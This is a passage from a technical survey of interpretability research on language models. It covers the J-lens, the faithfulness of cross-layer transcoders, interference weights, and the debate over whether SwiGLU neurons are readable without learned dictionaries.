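*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses a different method and reports a similar division, with shared representations in the middle layers and language-specific decoding in the late layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a fairly strict test of the late-layer claim. Its early latents can write to every later layer, so there is less benefit in placing a latent late unless it reads something the earlier layers don't yet contain. The middle-layer claim is harder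 to check with a CLT alone, because one shared latent can write different things to different layers.

A model can still represent the input language in the middle layers, where languages share concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the information it needs to continue the text in a form that the replacement did not change.

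### How a lens reading differs from a sparse dictionary

Each J-lens vector corresponds to a token, which serves as its label. The lens therefore needs no automatic labelling and takes much less compute to build than a sparse dictionary, but its labels can only express concepts that fit in one token. For example, "blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to join.

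The lens also leaves out most of what a layer contains. The active J-lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. To compare the lens with SAE features, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each feature's writing direction by the lens matrix and checked whether the resulting scores picked out a few words. Excluding features that mainly predict the next token, the share that passed this test began to rise at the start of the middle band and peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. Many of the remaining features had grammatical or bookkeeping roles. One responded to the loop variable in a countdown loop, and another to the first digit of a page range in a citation.

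An SAE page for a middle layer can show many punctuation and grammar features while the J-lens shows only topics at the same layer. Both are accurate, because the SAE describes the whole vector and the lens describes only the part that tends to lead to particular words.

The lens's output also depends on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage with fixed line widths, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no number tokens appeared among the top lens tokens. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. Similarly, past-tense sentences moved a separate probe for tense by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A concept missing from the lens at some layer may still be present and in use there.

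### Replications and criticism

Gurnee and colleagues compare the middle band to the "global workspace" of a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic invited outside comments, including from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but think that counting 25 active concepts exaggerates the workspace's capacity, because several tokens often describe one idea. Anthropic's tests with lists of unrelated words support this, since only about six of the words were present at a time across the whole band, and one or two at any single layer.

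They also objected that the first draft had not shown the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry that the theory requires. The experiment with mixed country names partly answers this objection, but they still say it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that his team replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He expects the lens to be useful but limited, mainly as a source of hypotheses about odd behaviour. Anthropic asked for the review, but a competing company did the replication.

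*J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the J-lens with the logit lens by how high each ranks the correct answer. The J-lens ranked it lower in all 11 layers tested, placing it at 11,184 in the first and reaching single digits only in the last. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the output of Sonnet 4.5, which makes this result less surprising. But the post also reports that the J-lens did worse on a task where the theory behind it predicts it should do better, and that result is harder to dismiss.

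The failure may be because GPT-2 is too small or too old to have such a band. Gurnee and colleagues studied mostly large production models and say they don't know how the effect changes with size. A lack of data probably does not explain the failure, since the post used 150 sequences and the lens outperformed competing methods on Sonnet 4.5 with as few as 10. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page lets readers try the tool on open models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. On the spider question, it shows "spiders" as the top entry in a Qwen model.

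### One prompt through Gemma-2-2B

The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, described earlier, allows a test of the common summary on an open model. Rearranged by depth, the features that Hanna and colleagues grouped by hand look like this, with layer numbers in brackets:

| Layers | On "capital" and "state" | On "Dallas" | On "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | state (0), capital (1, 3) | – | – |
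| 4–7 | capital (4, 6), state (6) | Texas (4, 7) | capital cities / say a capital city (7) |
| 8–13 | – | – | – |
| 14–17 | capital (15) | Texas (14, 16) | capital cities / say a capital city (16, 17) |
| 18–21 | – | Texas (19, 20) | preposition followed by place name (18, 19), capital cities / say a capital city (21) |

The order roughly fits the summary, since the earliest features concern words in the prompt and features tied to the coming answer become more common later. But features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions, appear in layer 4 of 26, well before the depth at which the J-lens became readable in Sonnet 4.5. A feature for "capital" is still active in layer 15, after the first Texas features. The stages overlap, and different stages run on different tokens at the same time.

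The Texas label also persists, appearing on the same token from layer 4 to layer 20. It covers six latents from six different MLPs rather than one unchanged feature, and each MLP may add to the Texas information or strengthen it. The empty row for layers 8 to 13 means only that the researchers selected no grouped features there.

### Words, then concepts, then output

The last part of the summary has the best support. In the final layers of Sonnet 4.5, all three lenses agree with each other and with the model's next token. Some of this agreement is expected, because each lens translates into output words and has little computation left to approximate. Removing "France" in late layers is better evidence, because it made the model less likely to output the word regardless of the task.

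The claim that early layers contain only words is the weakest, because sparse dictionaries find concepts in those layers. Examples include Texas in layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B and the latent for Estonia, described earlier, in layer 2 of GPT-2 small. The lens shows little in early layers, but this may be because it cannot decode them.

The choice of dictionary could produce part of the pattern. SAEs on the residual stream make concepts look persistent, while transcoders make the same model look more changeable because they capture only what each MLP adds. A wide dictionary may also split concepts more at some depths than at others, which would make the concepts seem to become more specific or more general with depth. Even with the same L0 at every layer, latents in the middle layers may come out broader, because those layers are often harder to reconstruct and each active latent has to account for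 more. Neuronpedia's use of different labelling methods at different layers, described earlier, adds another bias.

The pattern may also depend less on SAE training than it appears to. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The residual stream starts as little more than the identity of a token, and later layers add context. Even a nearly random dictionary might therefore yield latents that look like words in early layers and like topics in later ones. Running such dictionaries at every layer, with the same width, L0, site and labelling method as the trained ones, would show how much of the pattern depends on learned features.

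## Whether transcoder circuits follow the model's own computation

The choice of dictionary can change both the apparent steps between concepts and the depth at which the concepts seem to arise. A transcoder computes its own approximation of an MLP, and an attribution graph shows the steps of that approximation, which may or may not be the steps the model takes.

### Three meanings of faithfulness

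Researchers use the word "faithful" for three different properties of a transcoder:

- **Output prediction:** its output is close to the MLP's, as measured by FVU.
- **Preserved behaviour:** the model still produces much the same output when transcoders replace its MLPs.
- **Shared steps:** its latents correspond to intermediate results that the model itself computes and uses.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, uses the word for the first two. In one test, transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs at once on 512 prompts, and the images stayed qualitatively the same. The paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, but similar images are evidence only that the model's behaviour was preserved.

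Chris Olah of Anthropic calls the third property mechanistic faithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where different algorithms produce the same sorted list. For example, in the earlier test by Korznikov and colleagues, the transcoder predicted the MLP's output closely but recovered the model's true writing directions only roughly.

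Olah adds that a single-layer transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model's own computation, because it has to predict the model's true vector after just one nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matched after every operation would probably be the same program. His toy model shows that a transcoder can still diverge within that limit.

### Memorising a repeated example

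The toy model is a single layer that returns the absolute value of each input. It does this with two neurons per input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For x_i = −0.4, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. In each example, most inputs are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds the correct solution, with one latent for each neuron.

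Olah then added one fixed example to the training data many times over. Its first three inputs are 1 and all others are 0. The correct solution needs three active latents for this example, but the transcoder can save two of them by learning a latent that responds to the whole example, p:

contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The dot product p·x is 3, so with λ = 1 and b = 2 the latent's activation is 1, and it writes the correct answer to all three outputs at once. The layer itself has no special mechanism for p. Olah found such a latent when the repeated example made up only 5% of the data. The ordinary latents for the three inputs had also rotated so that they stayed inactive on p. Memorisation requires both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and their product determined how much the transcoder memorised.

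The error is visible on inputs close to p. If the first three inputs are all 0.9, the layer outputs 0.9 for each. The memorised latent outputs 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, and the ordinary latents are still inactive. Such inputs almost never occur in the training data, so they barely affect the FVU.

Olah tests for memorisation by measuring how far a latent's output on p points along p as a whole, then subtracting the latent's largest contribution to any one of the three outputs. The memorised latent writes (1, 1, 1), which scores 3/√3 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary latent that writes (1, 0, 0) scores 1/√3 − 1, which is negative and counts as 0. The measure works only if researchers already know which example to test, so they can't use it to search a language model for memorised cases.

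### Matching the Jacobian

A more general test compares Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. At p, raising the first input by 0.1 raises only the first output of the layer by 0.1. In the transcoder it raises all three outputs, because the memorised latent responds to their sum. For these three inputs, the two Jacobians are

layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

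transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

The layer and the transcoder produce the same output at p, but the squared difference between their Jacobians is 6. Olah added this difference to the training loss as a penalty. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a great deal of computation, so he compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average. The memorised latent disappeared, but the latents for the three inputs remained slightly rotated.

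A transcoder can partly avoid this penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so they add little to an L1 penalty, but they still have a large effect on the Jacobian. The tanh penalty reduces the incentive to learn them. Matching the layer's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian also contains traces of the other features those neurons represent, and a transcoder that matched it exactly would have to reproduce those traces.

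Olah calls the results preliminary and has low confidence in them. They show that memorisation can happen and that a remedy works in one small case. They do not show how often transcoders for language models memorise. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since used Jacobians to compare transcoders for real models with the models' own neurons.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A CLT has more room to diverge, because its latents can write directly to much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper listed at the ICML conference, demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes

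(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are both 1, so i = 1. If c and d are equal instead, only e is 1, and i = 0.

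The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the values that should then be zero.

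The CLT therefore replaced a two-step circuit, from a–d to e–h to i, with two one-step circuits, from a–d to e–h and from a–d to i. A graph built from the CLT would show the intermediate values e–h but not that the answer i depends on them. In the real network, the second-layer neuron computes i from e–h, and nothing else writes i. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same data recovered both steps, because the second-layer transcoder had to compute i from that layer's own input.

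### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

The sparsity constraint on a CLT does little to limit how many layers an active latent writes to. TopK has no effect on this, because it limits only the number of active latents. With JumpReLU and the tanh penalty, the penalty depends on the joint length of a latent's decoder vectors, which grows more slowly than their number.

Suppose each decoder vector has length 1, each latent has an activation of 1, and the constant inside the tanh is 1. If one latent writes to two layers, its decoder vectors have a joint length of √2 and its penalty is tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. Two latents that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. If both options reconstruct the outputs equally well, training favours the single latent, even if the model computes the result in two steps.

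A lookup table may need a separate latent for every case. The toy model has only 16 possible inputs, but a model with 20 binary inputs would have more than a million. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts may be impractical for much of what a language model does. A CLT could still use them for frequent or memorised text, where a few latents would cover many training examples.

### The evidence from language models

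To look for signs of the same shortcut in a real model, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. One would expect this difference if early latents took over later computation.

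The pattern differs in a larger model. In the JumpReLU CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, the average number of active latents per layer ranged from 1.35 to 28.49 and peaked in layer 16 of 36. The incentive evidently doesn't concentrate most of the activity at the start of every model, though it may still affect this one, since the early layers of their Cross-Layer TopK version also received surprisingly many latents.

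The researchers also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. With single-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the predicted token. With a CLT, nearly all the contributions came from latents in the first two layers. This comparison is hard to interpret because a CLT is supposed to represent a persistent feature once, at the layer where it first appears, so even a faithful CLT would move contributions to earlier layers. The two sets of transcoders also came from different teams, so differences in training may explain part of the result.

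A more specific case study examines why Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the single-layer graph, some late features promote forms of "sell" and others promote present-tense verbs in general. The present-tense features were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new texts with lists of such verbs, and in none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented.

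The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" feature connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model had memorised the licence. The single-layer graph suggests that general knowledge of grammar also contributes. The result on the invented licence favours the single-layer account, because memorisation can't explain it. But as one reader objected, a gap in one CLT could also be an ordinary training failure. Lange and colleagues concede that in this example the CLT could be right and the single-layer transcoders could have added structure that the model doesn't use.

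### Can unusual inputs settle the question?

Another reader argued that faithfulness matters only if it affects predictions on unusual inputs, and proposed testing the toy model on numbers other than +1 and −1. A simplified version of the lookup table shows how such a test could work. Suppose the latent for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the other three "true" latents have the same form. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, then e = 2 in the original network, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, although c XOR d is false. All four lookup latents are inactive, so the table returns 0, which is the correct logical answer but fails to predict the network's mistake.

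Lange and colleagues welcomed the test but rejected the definition. Two systems could both multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and their answers would match on every input. Testing a circuit on unusual inputs can therefore show that it is wrong, but not that it is right. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour, but anyone who wants to know whether a model really performs the calculation it writes down needs evidence about the intermediate steps.

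The proposed remedies are largely untested. Lange and colleagues thought the most promising was to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to ten layers is ten times the penalty for writing to one, rather than √10 times. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would also reduce the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400, though a latent could still skip steps within its five layers.

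### Interference weights

A circuit can mislead even when the transcoder is accurate. Virtual weights connect every latent to every later one, including latents that are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trace many of the connections between unrelated latents to superposition. Their simplest example is a model trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, using 100 of the 10,000 possible connections. But 20 dimensions can't keep 100 features completely separate, so some of the other 9,900 connections have nonzero weights, called interference weights. Retraining the model from a different starting point produced similar useful weights but different interference weights.

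Interference weights are a real part of the model, so reproducing them does not make a transcoder unfaithful. But it is wrong to interpret them as something the model has learned to do. An attribution graph avoids much of this problem because it includes only features active on one prompt. Olah and colleagues give this as the main reason Anthropic's team developed attribution graphs. The problem is more serious for anyone who tries to infer general rules from the weights alone.

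In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified such weights in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. With a transcoder in place of its MLP, they expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored these weights in two ways:

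- **Effectiveness** estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, in either direction.
- **Helpfulness** is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. It is negative for a harmful weight.

For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, the first measure is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the token. Suppose w and s are both 1. If p is 0.5, the effectiveness is 0.125. If p is 0.0001, it is about 0.00005, or 2,500 times smaller. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model already make its target very unlikely.

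In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. The transcoder can't have caused the misleading weight, because this path runs directly from the input token to the output.

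Large weights can be helpful or misleading. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text helpfully led to Chinese characters and punctuation, but those for a feature that responds mainly to French word endings led to Arabic script. Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens come from the same kind of weight, so interference may explain some of the odd tokens there, such as "pheres" for the latent labelled "atomic".

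Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, if the effects of removing weights add up. That is about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. Filtering out interference is therefore not enough to make even this tiny model easy to read, and the researchers suspect that they need a better set of features. Calculating helpfulness for every weight also takes too much computation, even for a model this small.

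### What a user of a graph can check

The most direct check is to change a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used the editing method MEMIT to change single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They then looked for CLT features that were active only after the edit and activated them in the unedited model. This raised the new answer's score much more than activating the same number of random features. It also raised the score more than activating features chosen for their influence in the graph (9.98 versus 5.90). Features chosen by influence worked as well or better for suppressing the old answer. Individual features rarely did much to raise the new answer's score or suppress the old answer.

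Such tests show that features affect the answer, but they can miss that the CLT skipped a step. In the Boolean network, changing an input would change the answer as the CLT predicts. A better test blocks the first layer's output from reaching the second layer. If the answer depends on that connection, the graph should contain an intermediate step. The answer could also depend on it if the model merely strengthens a feature over several layers, so it helps to compare the directions the two layers write in. If these are nearly perpendicular, the layers are probably performing separate steps.

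The share of influence that passes through error nodes is easier to check. Friedman and Song used the same CLT before and after each edit, so after the edit it still imitated the unedited MLPs. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by about 0.06. Neither changed noticeably on prompts about other subjects. The error nodes accounted for the part of the computation that the CLT no longer described.

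A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. The Boolean CLT reconstructs everything perfectly, so it would get a perfect score even though its circuit leaves out a step. In a real model, skipping steps can raise the replacement score by shortening the paths, so some of the CLTs' advantage over single-layer transcoders on this score could come from skipped steps.

Users can also build the graph twice, once with single-layer transcoders and once with a CLT. For the Copenhagen prompt described earlier, the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues collapsed a chain of single-layer features. The CLT gives the better summary if the chain only repeats one feature, but it omits a step if a later layer transforms the information. A step on which the two graphs disagree is a good place to intervene. Agreement makes a step more credible, although both kinds of transcoder could still have memorised the same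 repeated text.

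## Transcoder features compared with the model's own neurons

A transcoder is a separate network that only imitates the MLP, so it can memorise examples or skip steps. The MLP's own neurons avoid this risk because the model computes with them directly. Researchers moved to learned dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and most researchers attributed this to superposition. In late 2026 several groups argued that the neurons of current models are far more readable than previously thought, provided researchers treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and concentrate on strong activations. If they are right, much of the analysis described so far may not need a learned dictionary.

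### How a SwiGLU neuron works

In the simple MLP described earlier, each neuron computes one weighted sum of its input and applies a function such as ReLU. Most current models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. In SwiGLU, the version in the Qwen and Llama models, a neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps very negative ones close to zero, so g works like a gate for u. The neuron then adds a × w_down to the residual stream, where w_down is its fixed writing direction.

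When g = 3, SiLU outputs about 2.9. If u = 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its writing direction. If u = −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. When g = −3, the gate is almost closed, and the activation has a magnitude of only about 0.3 for either value of u.

A neuron's positive and negative activations also come from different inputs. If w_gate is (1, 0) and w_up is (0, 1), the activation is most positive for inputs that point roughly along the sum, (1, 1), and most negative for inputs along the difference, (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the sum. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same approximation for strongly active neurons in real models, and therefore count each neuron as two units. Even if each sign had only one meaning, a single description of the neuron would often have to cover two unrelated things.

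### Goodfire's argument

The most widely discussed case for neurons is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in models being readable. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

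His best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The images it doesn't respond to matter because an inventive observer can find something in common between almost any two pictures.

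Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches into related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another example from the essay, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, a neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they were "pr" words too.

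His main estimate for language models, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neuron sides, which he calls poles, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

### How Goodfire described and scored neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, followed the essay with more systematic tests. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%.

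They then studied what each neuron does in the model's circuits. For many cases where a neuron was active, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They also analyzed random directions as baselines. This comparison is essential because if random directions had equally few modes, the result would not be specific to neurons.

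Research agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. A separate judge model then used the descriptions in three tests:

- **Detection:** predicting whether the neuron is active in a passage. Accuracy was 95% when the alternatives were random texts.
- **Simulation:** predicting the activation on each token. In the range of strong activations, the predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
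- **Input synthesis:** writing a text that activates the neuron. Some of these texts produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

For the simulation test, suppose that removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that increase. A score of 73% then means that the predicted activations undo about 0.006. The simulation score is stronger evidence than the detection score, because a description that is too broad can still separate a neuron's texts from random ones. None of the three scores compares neurons with transcoder latents.

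Goodfire published a neuron atlas with the paper, so readers can browse the neurons themselves.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who worked with Anthropic, compared transcoder latents directly with neurons. They looked for "neuron features", which are latents that closely copy one neuron. They compared each latent's reading direction with the sum and difference of a neuron's two reading directions, and its writing direction with the neuron's. A latent counts as a neuron feature if both cosine similarities to the same neuron exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Unrelated directions in a space this large almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, though it is far from a perfect match. In most of the 13 open transcoders they examined, neuron features also formed a visibly separate cluster.

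Neuron features are a minority of the latents but are active much more often than the others. In the late layers of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, they make up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model, and their share of all activations rises from 57.9% to 82.8%. Part of the increase in dictionary share occurs because larger models have more neurons to copy while the transcoder stays the same width. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers.

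The shares also depend on training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and neuron features accounted for only 13–25% of activations. Copied neurons therefore account for most of a transcoder's activity in some suites but not in others.

Retraining the transcoder from a different random start gave another reason to take neuron features seriously. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million latents, only about 22,000 had a match, not many more than the 20,480 neuron sides in the layer. Just under half of the matched latents were neuron features, so some other latents also recur.

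In the TopK transcoders, many of the latents that did not resemble neurons had also barely moved from their random starting directions. This was not true of most of the active latents in a JumpReLU transcoder. When the researchers instead started each latent at a neuron's direction, 92% of latents still resembled a neuron on the reading side after training, up from 11%, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Evidently, very different dictionaries can do about equally well on the training objective.

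### The Jacobian test

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, which describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. They treated each matrix as one long vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the two. In Olah's toy model of memorisation, the layer and the transcoder gave the same output on the repeated example, but their Jacobians had a cosine similarity of only 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58.

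The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had a similarity to the MLP of about 0.3. Its neuron features alone reached the same value, while all its other latents together reached only about 0.05. Across the late layers, keeping just the most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

The neurons have an advantage in this test because each neuron that remains contributes an exact part of the MLP's own Jacobian. The difference within the transcoder is more informative, since the same training produced both groups of latents. It suggests that the latents with no neuron counterpart help to predict the MLP's output but don't capture how that output changes with the input. But a similarity of 0.3 means that the neuron features miss much of the layer's local behaviour. The test covers only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did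 not check it against larger interventions.

In two cross-layer transcoders, they also found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly combined the work of several layers would also resemble no single neuron, so the correlation can't show whether the connections are faithful.

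### Replacing the MLP with its strongest neurons

Earlier work had found that neurons replace the MLP less well than transcoders do. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same when they kept only the top neurons and set the rest to zero. The FVU was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. They then trained a single linear map to correct the result. This kept the model's output probabilities closer to the original than transcoders did, although the FVU remained much higher.

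They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no effect on the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but they trained the linear map partly on the model's output probabilities, whereas researchers normally train transcoders only to reconstruct the MLP's output. That difference may explain some of the neurons' lead.

The two methods can agree closely, as they do on addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in layer 18, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching latents in three transcoders. Removing those latents' contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

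### What counts as one meaning

Reactions to the essay ranged from euphoric to lukewarm. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI wrote that it might mark "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Evžen Wybitul observed that the interpretability researchers in his feed were saying "it's... fine". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

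The "do it yourself" neuron illustrates the disagreement. Cammarata can explain how its meanings are related, but anyone using it to detect "iy" would still get false alarms, because knowing why a neuron has several meanings doesn't reveal which one applies on a given token.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest judging neurons by their outputs as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the name "John", which doesn't appear in an automatic description of the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They interpreted the neurons' output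 directions with the J-lens, so concepts that don't fit in one token may be harder to find.

In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The new 90% figure is also not directly comparable with that result, as thezvi points out. It counts sides of neurons in a different model, judged with different tools and by a different standard. In a closer comparison reported by Hindustan Times, Cammarata used modern tools on 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Most of the increase could therefore come from better tools and a different standard rather than from differences between the models.

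Others object that even good labels leave most of the work of understanding a model undone. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, which neither label would reveal.

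### Weak activations

Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The other 94% are individually weak, but together they may matter, and they are harder to describe. Cammarata gives the example of a *Titanic* neuron that also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the same problem. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder latents when they used only the strongest activations, but the neurons' scores dropped noticeably relative to the latents' when they sampled from the full range. Transcoder features that copy neurons are also active only about a third as often as the neurons themselves. So one use of a transcoder is to separate a neuron's main use from its weaker ones.

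inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested Goodfire's sparsity result on 23 open models. Goodfire had kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 expert neurons in each layer, but had left untouched an additional shared expert that is active on every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. If all neurons compete in one ranking, it needs 12% to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

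Larger models need more neurons per token, though these are a smaller share of the model's total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if all these neurons had perfect labels, a reader would need some way to select and group them, as with attribution graphs.

### What transcoders may still add

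In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, transcoders have the clearest advantage on rare, specific patterns. They looked for the latent or neuron that best identified each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The selected latent's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron's almost never did. A standard accuracy measure did not reveal this difference, because the neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on it. In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

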